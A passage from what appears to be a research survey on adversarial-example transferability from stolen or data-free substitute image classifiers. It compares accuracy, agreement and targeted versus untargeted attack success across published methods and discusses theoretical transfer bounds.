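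These results are consistent with the DFME comparison. They follow one method as it receives more training, which improves most things about a substitute at once, including accuracy and ASR. The DFME comparison is between different methods, and the higher accuracy there came with almost the same ASR. Even within Shi and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was a poor guide to how much ASR changed, since accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8% while ASR rose by 30.5 points.

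Accuracy and ASR can also move in opposite directions within one run. During pre-training, Shi and colleagues' substitute kept gaining accuracy after its ASR had peaked. The substitute had not yet received any responses from the victim. Its accuracy gains came from the pictures and their class names, so there was no reason for it to become more like that victim. This may be why accuracy and ASR rose together across query budgets but not during pre-training.

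### Targeted success as a stricter test

In a targeted attack, the chosen class has to overtake every other class, not just the correct one. If z stands for the victim's logits on the altered image, y for the correct class and t for the target, the conditions are:

Untargeted: z_j > z_y for at least one class j

Targeted: z_t > z_j for every other class j

Suppose a victim model gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 6 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck". An untargeted attack only needs to remove the 2-point lead of "cat" over "dog". It succeeds if the victim outputs "dog", even though the substitute may have indicated that the image was moving towards "frog". A targeted attack that aims for "truck" has to raise that logit by more than 5 relative to "cat" and more than 3 relative to "dog". For this, the substitute has to indicate where the victim's "truck" region is, not just a direction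 out of "cat".

The direction out of the correct class can be quite inaccurate. Let m be the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and let g be the gradient of that lead with respect to the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε at an angle θ from the direction that reduces the lead fastest, the lead shrinks by about ε‖g‖cos θ. The attack succeeds if

ε‖g‖ cos θ > m

With m = 2, ‖g‖ = 8 and ε = 1, cos θ only has to exceed 0.25, so the substitute's direction can be up to 75° off. A cosine of 0.25 is still far better than chance, because two random directions for an image with 3,072 values typically have a cosine of about 0.02. A high untargeted ASR therefore shows that the substitute has learned something about the victim's gradients, but it doesn't require a close match.

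Yang and colleagues attacked a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-100, using PGD for both goals:

| Method | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DFME | 81.88% | 3.469% |
| DFMS | 74.72% | 2.819% |
| DFTA | 68.68% | 4.997% |
| IDEAL | 70.27% | 5.048% |
| DisGUIDE | 92.35% | 29.02% |
| STDatav2 | 87.39% | 18.58% |
| KOEnsAttack | 96.73% | 42.87% |

DFME fooled the victim on more than four-fifths of the images but could rarely make it output a particular wrong class. Its targeted score of 3.469% suggests only slight control, since chance alone would give about 1% with 99 wrong classes. Scores in the table vary much more for targeted attacks, where the best is 15 times the worst, than for untargeted attacks, where the best is 1.4 times the worst. The ranking also changes, with DFTA last in untargeted attacks but ahead of DFME and DFMS in targeted ones.

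DaST's results on Azure show a similar contrast. With BIM, the more accurate label-based substitute had a success rate less than 2 points higher than the probability-based one in untargeted attacks, but almost 21 points higher in targeted attacks. This compares only one pair of substitutes, but the result is what we would expect if targeted attacks require a closer copy of the attacked model.

However, a low targeted success rate doesn't prove that the substitute is a poor copy, because the attack may be too weak. Against a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, KOEnsAttack's targeted success rate was 5.021% with FGSM and 69.79% with BIM, though both attacks used the same substitute. FGSM takes a single step, which often moves an image out of its correct class but seldom into a chosen class out of a hundred.

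### Gradient alignment and smoothness

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) sets out a general theory of transfer that also uses a linear approximation of the loss. Two of the three factors it identifies appear in the condition above. One is the size of the victim's gradients, ‖g‖, which matters because a victim whose output changes quickly is easier to fool. The other is the alignment between the two models' gradients, cos θ, which is the only one of these two factors that compares the models.

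The third factor is how much the loss used to build the attack varies from one training set to another. A complex model can have an irregular loss with many small peaks. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail even against the same kind of model trained on different data. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks built on simpler source models, whose loss varies less, typically transfer better. They tested many kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. But their attacker couldn't query the victim, so the results may apply less well to a complex substitute trained on the victim's responses.

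They also note that examples which the source model misclassifies with high confidence are more likely to transfer than those that barely cross its boundary. This helps explain why C&W had the lowest untargeted scores for DaST's substitute on CIFAR-10. C&W minimises the perturbation, so it tends to stop just past the substitute's boundary, and the example fails if the victim's boundary is slightly further away. BIM continues past the substitute's boundary, so it can succeed even if the two boundaries are some distance apart. C&W had the highest targeted score, but its perturbations in that test were also the largest.

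*TRS* (2021) also considers smoothness, which limits how fast a model's gradient can change. A model is β-smooth if moving an image by a distance d changes the gradient of its loss by at most βd. A straight-line estimate from the gradient of how much the loss changes over a distance ε is wrong by at most βε²/2. If the estimate is 2 and ε is 1, the error is at most 0.5 when β is 1, but could be as large as 5 when β is 10. When β is large, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the allowed region.

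The paper derives a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which its authors simplify to

C − k√(1 − s)

where s is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. C and k are positive and depend on the models' error rates and smoothness, the perturbation size and how well the attack works on the source model. Greater alignment and greater smoothness both raise the bound. The converse is less simple. Two rough models can have gradients at right angles almost everywhere and still have boundaries that lie close together, so attacks may transfer between them. Right-angled gradients guarantee low transfer only if the models are also smooth.

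This theory can't explain DaST's substitute on CIFAR-10. *TRS* counts an attack as transferring only if both models classified the original image correctly, so a substitute that is 25.15% accurate can't have a transfer rate above 25.15% of all images. Its untargeted BIM success rate could be higher, at 59.71%, because ASR doesn't require the substitute to classify the original image correctly. The bound also subtracts both models' error rates, which add up to about 85% if the victim is 90% accurate, so the guarantee could be at most about 15% before the other deductions. Transfer can still be high when the guarantee is low, as the first substitute in the two-number example shows.

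*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) builds on this bound but focuses on what an attacker can control: how often the attack fools the source model, that model's error on clean images, its smoothness, and its gradient similarity to the victim. The paper treats the first two as easy to get right and studies how training affects the others. But clean error is not always easy to reduce in data-free substitutes, as DaST's accuracy shows.

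Robustness to attack is not a reliable sign of a good source model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by their accuracy under a white-box attack and picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlation between this accuracy and the success of transfer attacks ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. The paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, and the test could easily miss a real one of that size.

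Other explanations concern the region around the image. According to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023), earlier work found that some perturbations fail to transfer because they end in small pockets that exist in only one of the models. Adversarial examples at flat peaks in the loss may transfer better than those at sharp ones because a small mismatch between the models matters less at a flat peak. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) argues that different models' boundaries partly line up near natural images but can differ greatly further away, where attacks rely more on quirks of the source model. If so, agreement on clean images may overstate how similar two models are at the points an attack reaches. Measuring agreement on the adversarial examples as well would test this.

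Gradient similarity and smoothness remain the usual starting points. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks commercial models that take both images and text, still cites them. Its theorem shows that its method beats a simpler one on the victim, but the result covers only a single gradient step and relies on assumptions about the victim's gradients that an attacker can't check.

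### The substitute, the attack and the victim

Only part of an ASR can therefore be credited to the substitute, because the rate also depends on the victim. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues built one set of adversarial examples on four standard classifiers together, then tested it on others. With a basic ensemble attack, the examples fooled a ViT 32.2% of the time and Visformer, another transformer-based classifier, 67.5% of the time. The source models and examples were the same in both tests, so the whole difference came from the victims.

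The choice of attack can even change which victim looks easier to fool. The basic attack succeeded 65.3% of the time against Swin, a third transformer-based classifier, about twice its rate against the ViT. Ghost, an attack built on the same four models, succeeded 9.9% of the time against Swin and 18.2% against the ViT. Saying that a substitute "transfers well" is therefore incomplete without naming the attack and the victim.

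Results for data-free attacks vary in the same way, but are harder to interpret. In Yang and colleagues' targeted tests on CIFAR-100, DFME had a success rate of 3.469% against the VGG-19, 14.53% against a ViT and 42.12% against a ResNet-34. DFME trained a new substitute for each victim, so the differences could come from how well the substitute copied the victim, how vulnerable the victim was, or both. Reporting each substitute's accuracy and its agreement with the victim would help separate these causes.

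A source model can also be useful without resembling the victim in general. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that under a permissive test, the choice of source model alone can produce a high transfer rate. To find a good source of attacks, it recommends models whose output is sensitive to only a few pixels, because perturbing those pixels is more likely to affect other systems with similar defences. This recommendation does not address whether the model gives the same answers as the victim.

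### How model-stealing research judges a substitute

Researchers who study model stealing want to know whether the attacker has obtained a working copy. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and left out those that measure only transferability, because those papers have a different purpose and often don't report how well the substitute performs the victim's original task. They recommend also measuring accuracy and agreement in such work, since some of the substitutes might be a significant advance in model stealing.

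They describe three goals that a thief might have. The strictest is to match the victim's answer on every possible input. The next is to match it on a particular kind of input, usually the kind the victim was built for, and the third is to achieve high accuracy on the victim's task. The second substitute in the two-number example meets the last two goals perfectly and fails the first. ASR can expose that failure, which is one reason to report ASR even when the aim is theft.

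Oliynyk and colleagues also avoid using transferability to compare papers, because it has no agreed measure. Across 12 papers that reported it, the largest perturbation ranged from 0.01 to 0.9. Most used FGSM or PGD. A larger perturbation makes transfer easier and may affect the score more than the method of stealing does. Accuracy and agreement have standard definitions, so they are easier to compare if papers use the same test images. The substitute's accuracy also needs to be read alongside the victim's, since 60% is close to a victim that scores 65% but far below one that scores 95%.

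The review considers transferability a valid measure of how similar two models are near their decision boundaries, but this is true only if the perturbations are small. In the two-number example, the first substitute's boundary was far from the victim's, but a large ε made its ASR 100%. DaST's substitute also had a high BIM success rate despite labelling most images differently from the victim. To compare boundaries, a researcher could lower ε until the ASR falls well below 100%, or use an attack like C&W that stops soon after crossing the substitute's boundary.

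Researchers would need almost no extra work to report agreement between the substitute and the victim in data-free attack papers. They already collect the victim's label for every clean test image to decide which images are eligible for an untargeted attack. They only need to run the same images through the substitute and count the matches.
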